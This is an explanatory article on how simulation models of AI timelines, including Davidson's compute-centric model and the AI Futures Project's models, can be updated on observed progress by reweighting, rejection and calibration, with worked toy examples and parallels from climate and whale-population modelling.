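# Conditioning simulation models of AI timelines on observed progress

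## What AI timeline simulations contain and what can be observed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every cognitive task that human professionals do. Many timelines come from expert surveys or prediction markets. Others come from simulation models, which are sets of equations for how computing power, algorithms and spending grow. A forecaster runs the equations forward from the present until the simulated AI reaches the chosen level, and the year in which that happens is the forecast.

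*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gave 2043 as its model's median year for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. A reader with three more years of data can update the range of dates from a 2023 forecast like this one. If chips, algorithms and budgets grew just as the model assumed, the range needs no change except to drop the dates that have already passed. If they grew faster, the dates should probably move closer, but how far depends on which assumptions were wrong, and the data bear directly on only some of them. Few people outside the modelling groups have done this checking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists independent validation of influential models among the things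 the field lacks.

### The simplest simulation

A developer trains an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers also make algorithmic progress by finding methods that reach the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP used with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. At that rate, a 2025 training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP, measured against 2020 software. Forecasters count these large quantities in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten.

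The simulation then needs a finishing line. This is the compute requirement, the effective compute that the model assumes is enough to reach the milestone. In Davidson's shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With a requirement in hand, the arithmetic is short:

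years to arrival = (OOMs between today's largest run and the requirement) ÷ (OOMs gained per year)

In a hypothetical example, the largest run today has 10²⁶ effective FLOP and the milestone requires 10³⁶, so ten OOMs remain. The milestone arrives in ten years at one OOM a year, and in twenty at half an OOM a year.

Effective compute in the largest training run equals the money spent on it, times the operations each dollar buys, times the quality of the software, so its yearly growth in OOMs is the sum of the growth rates of all three. That growth can slow. In Davidson's toy model, where AI doesn't assist research, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 later, because developers can raise the share of the world's AI chips used in one training run only until they run out of chips. In his full model, partly capable AI also speeds up the research that produces its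 successors. This feedback shortens the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them by a factor of about 2.5.

### Why forecasters run thousands of draws

Nobody knows the requirement or the future growth rates, so a forecaster writes down a probability distribution for each unknown, samples one value from each, and runs the simulation. Each set of sampled values, together with the future it produces, is called a draw. The spread of dates across all the draws is the arrival distribution. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, presents results from 10,000 draws of Davidson's model. Epoch AI also wrote the code.

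A single run at the best-guess values would take less compute, but it can mislead. If growth in the invented example is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 1.5 OOMs a year, the arrival times are 20, 10 and 6.7 years. Their average is about 12 years, while a single run at the middle growth rate gives 10, because slow growth adds more years than fast growth saves.

Davidson's own results show a larger effect, with a different cause. His best-guess inputs gave five years for the move from 20% to 100% automation, while the median draw gave three. Part of the difference arises because the uncertain inputs constrain one another. His best guess for the effective FLOP gap, the additional effective compute needed to go from 20% to full automation, was four OOMs. But if full automation lies only three OOMs above the largest run to date, the gap cannot be four. Excluding such impossible pairs lowered the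 median gap to about 3.3 OOMs and the median duration to about four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowered the median duration by roughly another year.

The draws also spread widely and unevenly. Davidson's 10th percentile for that stretch was 0.8 years and his 90th was 12.5. Arrival dates are skewed in the same way, with a long tail of late years, and this has caused public confusion. The year in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario of superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Their median dates were later, and in November 2025 they added a note saying so.

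A long tail also means that new data may not narrow the range of arrival dates. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that scenario, whether a year of data should reduce its uncertainty. The group replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily rise. Evidence for later arrival shifts probability to years when compute and research staff grow more slowly, so the same uncertainty about orders of magnitude covers more calendar time.

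Each draw is a complete simulated history, so a forecaster can update on observed progress by comparing the draw's 2024 and 2025 with the real ones and giving more weight to the draws that fit.

### The milestones

Dates from two models are comparable only if the models forecast the same event, and often they do not. Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. AI would meet this definition before it had taken over office work. Davidson expects the gain in capability to take about three years and deployment to take roughly ten.

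The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AC exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

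How much definitions matter is plain from the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, whose respondents put machines that outperform humans at every task at a median of 2047, and the full automation of labour at 2116. That is 69 years between two events that a casual reader might take for one. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, which human researchers then checked and revised.)

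### Three families of models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) simulates spending, chips and software, with AI automating a growing share of chip and software research. It outputs an arrival year and a takeoff speed, measured as the time between 20% and 100% automation.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which combines a compute-based model of AI with a model of the whole economy. A simulated planner decides how much to invest in AI, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

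The AI Futures Project has built two generations of models, one for *AI 2027* in April 2025 and its successor, the AI Futures Model, at the end of that year. Both focus on when AI will automate coding and research at a leading AI company, and both use measured trends in AI capabilities.

### What forecasters can measure

Training compute is in principle the easiest quantity to observe, since a developer knows how many chips it ran and for how long, but outsiders know less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining research at the AI company Anthropic. Benchmark scores there had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute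 did not cause this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Outside forecasters have the finding but not the compute figures behind it.

Spending is easier to observe, though the models' data on it can be out of date. In 2023, Davidson used figures of about $20 billion a year for AI software research and $100 billion for hardware research. In an August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, forecaster Brendan Halstead wrote that the model's input series dated from December 2025 and that his expectations for AI capital spending had risen since then.

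Analysts infer gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing the compute that went into two systems of equal ability and attributing the saving to better algorithms. This requires a common measure of ability, but individual benchmarks saturate within months or a few years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. Its estimates of the rate of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. For comparison, Davidson (2023) cited two estimates for image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months and every 10 months.

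The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 on this index in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. The group uses the index to track effective compute in its own model, but has doubts about effective compute as a concept. Software efficiency can't be quantified until someone picks a measure of ability, and the group calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

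Time horizons measure ability more directly. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the time horizons in METR's series were doubling every 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. Both had previously used 5.5 months. Ho and colleagues estimated four to five months by converting the rise on their capability scale into time horizons.

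The error in the extrapolation grows quickly. The projected horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and that interval does not account for uncertainty in measuring the longest horizons.

Revenue can be observed from company accounts rather than tests. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a second-hand figure in thezvi's newsletter issue *AI #190*. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but warns that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company reserves for customers. A tenfold rise in revenue is therefore weak evidence for any particular rise in AI ability.

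Coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies software engineers' output, would be very useful to know, but estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo's median in August 2026 was 2. He treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and that METR itself thought was biased downward. An internal Anthropic survey in April had an average of 4. By October, employees with access to the company's best unreleased model were reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive in their work generally, not only in coding. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, because respondents put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor.

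### What they cannot measure

The compute requirement is for training a system that nobody has yet built. Until someone builds it, a large training run that falls short can only show that the requirement is higher. The requirement strongly affects forecasts of takeoff speed. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of under three years at about 50% with a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, and at about 70% with 10³¹. There may also be no amount of compute that would have been enough with 2020 algorithms. The 2020 Bio Anchors report left some probability for this, but Davidson's framework, which it inspired, assumes that some amount would have been enough. GATE has an optional setting in which simulated investors also don't know how compute turns into automation, and revise their beliefs as results arrive.

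Future returns to research are the other large unknown. Forecasters can estimate how much progress past research effort produced, but they cannot observe how much the next tenfold increase will produce, when the easier ideas are gone and AI does much of the work. In 2023 Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3, and automating 40% by about 1.8. METR has since estimated that one company, Anthropic, was improving its models at about twice the old pace in October 2026, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. METR saw no evidence that a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data would slow this pace over the following twelve months. But its understanding of those obstacles had changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it said it had no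 confidence in that conclusion.

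## How simulated futures are conditioned on data

Before any data arrive, a forecaster finds the chance of advanced AI by 2035 by counting the draws in which it has arrived by then. Conditioning means counting again, with draws that agree with recent history counting for more. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much more:

probability after the data = probability before × likelihood ÷ (sum of the same product over all draws)

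The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that draw were true. All draws start out equally probable, because the forecaster has already sampled plausible parameter values more often than implausible ones. The "before" terms therefore cancel, and the weight w of draw number i is its share of the total likelihood L:

wᵢ = Lᵢ ÷ (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample thousands of draws from the forecaster's distributions.
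2. Run the model for each draw from a past starting date up to today.
3. Compare the simulated quantities, such as growth in effective compute, with the measured ones.
4. Give each draw its weight.
5. Run the draws on to the milestone and read off the new arrival distribution. The new median is the date by which draws holding half of the total weight have arrived.

A forecaster who prefers an unweighted set of futures can then pick draws at random, with replacement, so that a draw with twice the weight turns up about twice as often. The statistician Donald Rubin described this method in the late 1980s as sampling-importance-resampling. The name refers to importance sampling, an older technique that *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) sets out in general form. In importance sampling, a statistician samples from a convenient distribution instead of the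 one she wants, and weights each sample by the wanted density divided by the density she used. Here the forecaster samples from her original distribution and wants that distribution multiplied by the likelihood, so each weight is just the likelihood. If she deliberately samples fast growth at three times the probability she assigns it, to get plenty of draws there, she must divide the likelihood of each of those draws by three.

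### Nine futures and one measurement

A small example has two unknowns. The gap between the largest training run and the compute requirement, G, is 4, 8 or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Growth in effective compute, g, is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 OOMs a year. All nine pairs are equally likely, and the milestone arrives after G/g years. This time ranges from 2.7 years (4 OOMs at 1.5 a year) to 24 years (12 OOMs at 0.5 a year), with a mean of 9.8 years.

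Two years pass, and analysts measure growth of 2.2 OOMs over them, with a standard error of 0.6. (G and all the arrival times still count from the start of those two years.) The draws simulated 1, 2 or 3 OOMs for the period. If the measurement error follows a normal distribution, the likelihood of a draw is

L = exp(−z² ÷ 2), where z = (measured − simulated) ÷ standard error

For growth rates g of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, z is 2, 0.33 and −1.33, and L is 0.135, 0.946 and 0.411. Dividing each L by the sum of the three gives weights of about 0.09, 0.63 and 0.28. The measurement gives no information about the distance G, so each distance keeps a weight of one third. The mean arrival time falls from 9.8 to 8.0 years and the standard deviation from 6.3 to 4.4 years. Both fall mostly because the slow draws, which include the arrivals at 16 and 24 years, lost nearly three quarters of their weight.

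The example also shows the widening that the AI Futures Project warned of. If the analysts had measured 1.0 OOM over the two years, with the same standard error, the weight on g = 0.5 would have risen to 0.80, the mean arrival to 14.4 years and the standard deviation to 6.8 years.

### How many draws remain

Weighting costs precision. If nearly all the weight sits on a few draws, the other thousands contribute almost nothing, and the usual gauge of this loss is the effective sample size (ESS):

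ESS = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The formula gives 9 when all nine weights are 1/9, 1 when all the weight is on one draw, and 6.2 after the growth measurement. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) proves that the formula equals 1 ÷ (1/n + nσ²), where σ² is the variance of the weights, so the effective size falls as the weights become more unequal. In this toy example, the nine pairs are the forecaster's entire range of beliefs, not a sample from it, so 6.2 only measures how concentrated the weights have become. In a real model with 10,000 draws, the same concentration would make the forecaster's estimates about as precise as 6,900 equally weighted draws would.

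Elvira and colleagues trace the formula to work by Augustine Kong in 1992, estimate that thousands of publications use it, and think it hard to defend even as a rough approximation. It is meant to approximate how many draws taken directly from the conditioned distribution would estimate a given result as precisely as the weighted set does. That number depends on the result. A weighted set can be good enough for a median arrival date but nearly useless for the chance of arrival within twelve months, if only three or four draws show arrival that soon. The formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same number for both. It also gives the full number of draws after resampling, even if the set then consists of one draw copied thousands of times, so a forecaster should calculate it before resampling.

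The effective size can also look acceptable when every draw fits the data poorly. Suppose the measurement had been 4 OOMs in two years, with a standard error of 0.3. The three closest draws simulate 3 OOMs, so they miss by more than three standard errors. But because the weights are shares of the total likelihood, those three draws would still take practically all the weight, and the effective size would be 3 out of 9. The forecaster can detect the problem by checking the likelihoods before dividing them by their sum. If even the largest is tiny, the true growth rate probably lies outside the range the forecaster sampled.

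### Evidence on a ratio

Growth measurements concern one unknown, but a benchmark score can depend on both g and G. Suppose a benchmark score rises in proportion to the distance covered and reaches 100% at the milestone. If the score rises by 25 points over the same two years, with a standard error of 10, then the benchmark measures 2g/G, the share of the distance covered in two years, as 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1.

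Three of the nine draws match this exactly: 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year, 8 at 1 and 12 at 1.5. All three cover a quarter of the distance in two years and arrive at year 8, so the forecaster can't tell from the benchmark whether the distance is short and progress slow, or the distance long and progress fast. Real data on AI progress often fix only a ratio or a product in this way. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the forecaster multiplies the two likelihoods for each draw and divides by the total over all the draws.

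| Distance G | Growth g | Arrival (years) | Weight after growth measurement | Simulated 2g/G | Weight after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.030 | 0.25 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.211 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.092 | 0.75 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 1 | 8.0 | 0.211 | 0.25 | 0.380 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.092 | 0.375 | 0.076 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 24.0 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.014 |
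| 12 | 1 | 12.0 | 0.211 | 0.167 | 0.269 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 0.092 | 0.25 | 0.165 |

Adding up the last column by distance gives weights of 0.07 on 4 OOMs, 0.48 on 8 and 0.45 on 12. The benchmark alone would have left 0.21 on 4 OOMs. The weight falls to 0.07 because the growth measurement had already put 91% of the weight on growth of 1 or 1.5. At those speeds, we would already have covered half or three quarters of a distance of 4 OOMs, but the benchmark shows a quarter. The weights on growth hardly change and are now 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24.

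Mean arrival, which started at 9.8 years and fell to 8.0, rises to 9.2, and the effective sample size drops to 3.9. The standard deviation is now 2.9 years, less than half its initial value, so the evidence has not cancelled out even though the mean is close to where it started. Draws with arrival within six years held 39% of the weight after the growth measurement and now hold 9%. The median has been 8 years throughout, an accident of having only nine draws.

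The benchmark also makes the two unknowns, growth rate and distance, correlated. Before it, the average distance was 8 OOMs whatever the growth rate. Afterwards, the average is 6.2 OOMs among the slow draws, 9.5 among the middle ones and 10.7 among the fast ones. If a later measurement established that g was 1.5, the mean time to arrival would be 7.2 years. A forecaster who had ignored the benchmark would expect 5.3 years, because they would not have inferred a longer distance from faster growth.

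A forecaster can accidentally lose this link by publishing the new distributions of G and g separately and letting others sample from each independently. With the weights above, this gives a mean of 9.6 years and a standard deviation of 4.2. It loses much of the information from the benchmark, even though both published distributions are correct. The weighted draws preserve the link.

### Rejection and tolerance

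Rejection is a cruder method that needs no likelihood formula. The forecaster keeps a draw if its simulated past is close enough to the real one and discards it otherwise. The idea goes back to another of Rubin's papers, from 1984, where he used the algorithm to give an intuitive picture of Bayes' rule, according to *Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011). Geneticists put it to practical use in the 1990s because they could simulate how a population's genes had changed but could not write down the likelihood of the result. Simon Tavaré and colleagues used a version in 1997 that required an almost identical match, and in 1999 Jonathan Pritchard and colleagues extended it to continuous data, where an exact match never happens. Statisticians now call these methods approximate Bayesian computation.

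One application resembles AI forecasting in that the unknown is a date. To estimate when primates diverged from other mammals, Plagnol and Tavaré guessed a date, simulated a family tree of species from then to the present along with the fossils it would leave, and kept the guess if the simulated number of fossil species in each geological epoch was close to the real number.

The tolerance is the maximum distance allowed between a simulated draw and the observed data for the draw to be kept. Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results*, explains that the surviving draws follow Bayes' rule exactly when the tolerance is zero, and that every draw survives and the data have no effect when it is unlimited. A small tolerance is more accurate but rejects more draws, so the forecaster needs to run more simulations to keep enough of them.

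In the nine-draw example, the simulated growth differs from the measured 2.2 OOMs by 1.2 for the slow draws, 0.2 for the middle draws and 0.8 for the fast draws. A tolerance of 1.5 keeps all nine draws and gives a mean arrival of 9.8 years. A tolerance of 1.0 drops the slow draws, and the mean falls to 6.7 years. A tolerance of 0.5 also drops the fast draws, and the mean rises to 8.0 years. A forecaster could defend any of these tolerances, but the choice changes the mean arrival by up to about three years.

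Wilkinson proved that rejection is exact Bayesian inference for a model whose error is equally likely to take any value within the tolerance and never exceeds it. He thinks this describes most errors poorly. In the example, a tolerance of 1.0 treats an error of 0.99 OOMs as just as likely as no error, and an error of 1.01 as impossible. He instead keeps each draw with a probability that declines as the distance grows, following whatever error distribution the scientist believes in. With the normal error used above, this keeps the middle draws 95% of the time, the fast ones 41% and the slow ones 14%. These are the same three likelihoods as before, so on average his method reproduces the weights.

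Wilkinson argues that the error term should cover faults in the model as well as measurement noise, because even with the best possible parameter values a model does not reproduce history perfectly. AI timeline models mostly produce smooth curves once their parameters are set, while real progress comes in jumps. Leaving out model error makes the data look more informative than they are. If the forecaster in the example thinks the model can be off by 0.8 OOMs over two years, on top of the measurement error of 0.6, the combined standard error is 1.0. The weights on growth then become 0.22, 0.45 and 0.33, and the mean arrival is 8.9 years instead of 8.0.

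Some users avoid choosing a tolerance by keeping a fixed share of the draws, those closest to the data, which is the version listed in *Approximate Bayesian Computation sequential Monte Carlo via random forests* (2024). This guarantees a usable number of accepted draws even when none of them fits, so the forecaster should report how far the farthest accepted draw was from the data.

### From 1.6 million climates to 841

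Climate science uses rejection and reweighting together, on a scale that no AI forecast has approached. In *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024) conditioned FaIR, a small climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions and can simulate hundreds of years in a second. The team sampled 1.6 million sets of values for the model's 45 uncertain parameters.

They rejected every draw whose simulated temperatures for 1850 to 2022 had a root-mean-square difference of more than 0.17 °C from the observed ones, which left 224,342 draws, or 14%. They then weighted the remaining draws to match eight target distributions at once, including those for warming so far, ocean heat uptake, carbon dioxide concentration and the long-run warming from doubling that concentration. The effective sample size after weighting was 4,356, and they picked a final set of 841 from the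 weighted draws. Their rule of thumb is that the final set needs at least about 500 members and that the effective sample size should be around five times as large as the final set. Anyone who cannot meet both conditions has to start with more draws, sample them differently or relax a constraint.

Smith and colleagues call the 0.17 °C threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because the spread in present-day warming among the surviving draws was then about the same as the uncertainty assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and they worried that a stricter threshold would rule out too much. They also noticed that the draws that matched history best tended to have little random variation from year to year, since a smooth run has fewer chances to stray. Their final set may therefore understate natural variability. A forecaster who scores AI draws by their distance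 from a noisy record should expect the same preference for smooth draws.

Reweighting left the 5–95% range of future warming about as wide as rejection alone did, but it removed much of the extreme tails, which include the very high warming that many users of climate forecasts worry about most.

Other releases also discard nearly all their draws. *FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set* (2021) contains the 2,237 draws, out of an initial million, that the IPCC used in its Sixth Assessment Report. The later calibration v1.6, described in *fair calibration data*, again keeps 841 of 1.6 million. Climate modellers can be this strict because they have more than 170 years of temperatures to test against. A few years of data on AI will usually leave the weights much flatter.

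### Four ways in which data enter a model

AI forecasts usually incorporate data by methods other than reweighting and rejection. A forecaster can overwrite an input with its measured value, solve for a parameter separately in each draw, or change a distribution by hand. The nine draws give quite different dates depending on the method.

| Method applied to the nine draws | Mean arrival (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
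|---|---|---|
| No data | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Overwriting the two past years of growth | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| Overwriting the growth rate for good | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Reweighting on the growth measurement | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Revised judgement: drop g = 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| Per-draw calibration to the benchmark | 8.0 | 0 |
| Reweighting on growth and benchmark | 9.2 | 2.9 |

Overwriting replaces an assumed input with the measured one. In the milder form, the forecaster enters 2.2 OOMs for the two years that have passed and leaves her assumptions about future growth unchanged. Every simulation then starts from the measured level, but uncertainty about the future barely shrinks. In the stronger form, she also sets future growth, g, to 1.1 OOMs a year in every draw. This removes all uncertainty about growth, which two years of noisy data cannot justify. Neither form uses the standard error of 0.6.

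Even the mild form can shift a forecast noticeably. Smith and colleagues ran their procedure twice with the same temperature constraints, once using emissions data through 2014 and a scenario for the years to 2022, and once using estimates of actual emissions through 2022. The newer data raised the median peak warming in the lowest-emissions scenario from 1.57 °C to 1.69 °C.

Per-draw calibration solves for one parameter in each draw so that the draw reproduces an observed value exactly. In the example, a draw with growth g needs a distance of 8g to match the benchmark, which gives distances of 4, 8 or 12 OOMs. The distances and growth rates are each as uncertain as before, but every draw now arrives at year 8. This certainty about the date is false, because the benchmark had a standard error of 0.1. A share of 0.15 instead of 0.25 would mean arrival after 13 years, and 0.35 would mean arrival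 after 6.

The remedy is to sample the observed value too, so that the draws reflect its uncertainty. Smith and colleagues do this for the effect of air pollution on clouds, which cools the planet by an uncertain amount. For each draw, they sample the present size of the effect from a distribution that runs from −2.2 to +0.2 watts per square metre, then scale a parameter until the draw reproduces that size.

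Calibration also shifts errors from elsewhere in the model or its data into the solved parameter, and sampling does not fix this. Smith and colleagues adjusted the time methane stays in the atmosphere, once for the whole ensemble, until the simulated concentrations matched the measured ones. Their emissions data were probably too low, so methane had to last longer to make up the difference, and the fit gave a pre-industrial lifetime of nearly 17 years, much longer than larger climate models typically find. A timelines model that solves for, say, the compute requirement in each draw can go wrong in the same way if its estimate of coding uplift is too high. Each draw also keeps its full weight however strange the solved value is, so readers should compare the solved values with the range the forecaster thought plausible beforehand.

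Reweighting uses the standard error and accounts for the correlations that the data create between parameters. It works only with futures the forecaster has already simulated. It can reduce the weight on g = 0.5 to almost zero, but it cannot add g = 2 if no simulation used that value. It also cannot correct the model's equations unless the forecaster runs several models and weights them against each other. *Embedding Population Dynamics Models in Inference* (2007), a paper on fitting models of animal populations, describes that extension, giving the models equal initial weights when there is no reason to favor one. It also notes that uncertainty about the model itself had received little attention.

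In revised judgement, the forecaster looks at the data and changes a distribution by hand. In the example, she might decide that growth of 0.5 OOMs a year is no longer credible and treat 1 and 1.5 as equally likely. That gives a mean of 6.7 years, the same as rejection with a tolerance of 1.0. Bayes' rule would instead have left 9% probability on 0.5 and made 1 more than twice as likely as 1.5. Judgement can take in evidence that fits no formula, such as a suspicion that companies have trained their models on a benchmark's questions. It can increase or reduce uncertainty, and nobody else can recompute the revision.

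One forecast can combine all four, but it may then count the same evidence twice. This happens, for instance, if a forecaster shifts her growth distribution upward because compute has grown quickly and then reweights the draws on the same compute figures. Climate modellers face a similar problem. The IPCC's assessed range for long-run warming rests partly on the historical temperature record, and the FaIR ensemble uses both the range and the record. Smith and colleagues advise care in adding further constraints that are correlated with the existing ones.

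### When the forecaster also has a view on the answer

Forecasters sometimes change their inputs because the resulting date looks wrong to them. They are then using a direct opinion about the model's output, and it isn't obvious how to combine that with their beliefs about the inputs. Statisticians ran into the same problem when modeling whale populations.

Commercial hunting of bowhead whales had effectively ended by about 1915, but the Inuit still hunted them under quotas from the International Whaling Commission. To set a quota, the commission needed to know the replacement yield, the number of whales hunters could take in a year without shrinking the stock. It had relied on a deterministic model that added births, subtracted natural deaths and kills, and gave a single number. Adrian Raftery, Geof Givens and Judith Zeh published a probabilistic version in 1995. Their method, Bayesian synthesis,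 put probability distributions on the model's inputs, such as birth and death rates, and on its outputs, such as the present number of whales, and used the model to combine the two.

Wolpert (1995) objected in his *Discussion* of their paper in the same journal. *Embedding Population Dynamics Models in Inference* summarises his objection as saying that the method suffers from the Borel paradox, so its results depend on which of several equivalent ways of writing the model the statistician chooses.

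AI timelines can illustrate this. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the distance is 8 OOMs and thinks growth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs a year. Separately, she believes AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 4 to 20 years from now. Her model requires the arrival time to equal 8/g, where g is the growth rate, so she wants to keep only the pairs of growth rate and arrival time that satisfy this equation. But exact agreement between continuous quantities has probability zero, so she has to accept pairs that agree within a small margin and then let the margin shrink.

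If the margin is a fixed number of days, all growth rates stay equally likely and the mean arrival is 8.8 years. She could instead have expressed the date as the share of the distance covered per year, so that 8 years becomes 12.5% a year, and used a fixed margin in percentage points. A margin of one percentage point spans about five years around year 16 but only about half a year around year 5, so slow growth gets more weight and the mean arrival becomes 10.7 years. Both calculations use the same model and the same two beliefs, and shrinking the margin further does not make the two means agree.

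Poole and Raftery replied in 2000 with Bayesian melding. The forecaster first runs the input beliefs through the model to find the distribution of dates that they imply. She now has two distributions for the same quantity, the implied one and her direct opinion. She pools them by raising each to a power, with the two powers adding up to 1, and multiplying. In terms of draws, each weight is multiplied by

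(direct density ÷ implied density) to the power (1 − α)

where α is the share of trust that she places in the input beliefs. Because both densities are in the same units, any change of units affects them equally and cancels out. With α at one half, the example gives a mean arrival of 9.7 years, whether she works in years or in shares per year.

*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), Raftery's later account of the whale work, reports that the stock increased substantially while the Inuit hunt continued. This is weak evidence for the statistical method, because a cautious quota based on a worse model might have had the same result. The commission's first priority was to avoid a decline, so the low end of the distribution mattered more than its middle.

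Melding still requires the forecaster to choose α. In the example, trusting only the inputs (α = 1) gives 8.8 years and trusting only the direct opinion (α = 0) gives 10.7, the same two results that the change of units produced. Her readers can at least see which value she chose and dispute it.

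## 2020 to 2023: removing futures in which advanced AI should already exist

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the biological anchors report (Bio Anchors), which forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. She estimated the compute needed to train it from trends in machine learning and comparisons with biological systems such as the brain. Her median was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Her estimates spanned many orders of magnitude, and the low end approached the size of training runs that developers could already afford.

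If one of those low requirements were right, transformative AI would have been close in 2020, and it did not seem to be. Cotra adjusted her distribution of requirements to allow for this, according to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy of Davidson's summary. She changed this input to the forecast rather than rejecting simulated futures.

How much weight to give this evidence is a matter of judgement, because the compute requirement is loosely defined. An amount of compute counts as enough if experts in 2020 could have trained transformative AI after experimenting with that amount for two to five years. So a single training run of that size can fail to produce transformative AI without refuting the requirement. The evidence against it should build up over several years of work at that scale.

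Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's distribution but added one OOM, because AI that can do all cognitive tasks is probably harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. Davidson also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. Despite the similar distributions, the median forecast was 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in Davidson's model. In Cotra's best guess, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.36 OOMs a year at first and later by 0.26. Davidson expected more spending and modeled partly capable AI speeding up research.

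### From effective compute to automated tasks

Bio Anchors has a single endpoint. Davidson added earlier milestones by estimating, for each level of effective compute, the share of cognitive tasks that AI trained with it could perform. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. His best guess is that training with 10³⁶ effective FLOP is enough for 100% of tasks and 10³² is enough for 20%, an effective FLOP gap of four orders of magnitude.

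For the other shares he used what his full *Takeoff speeds report* calls a "pretty hacky" extrapolation. The code divides the gap, in OOMs, into seven equal steps and places each of the other shares a fixed number of steps below the top. The table shows the exponents (32 means 10³² FLOP) for the best guess and for a case with a higher requirement at the top but the same 20% point.

| Share of tasks | Steps below 100% | Requirement 10³⁶, gap 4 OOMs | Requirement 10³⁹, gap 7 OOMs |
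|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 30 | 28.5 |

In the model, AI automates a task only if there is also enough compute to run copies in place of all the people who do it. This requirement rarely delays automation. With the best-guess inputs, the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time anyone trained the first one.

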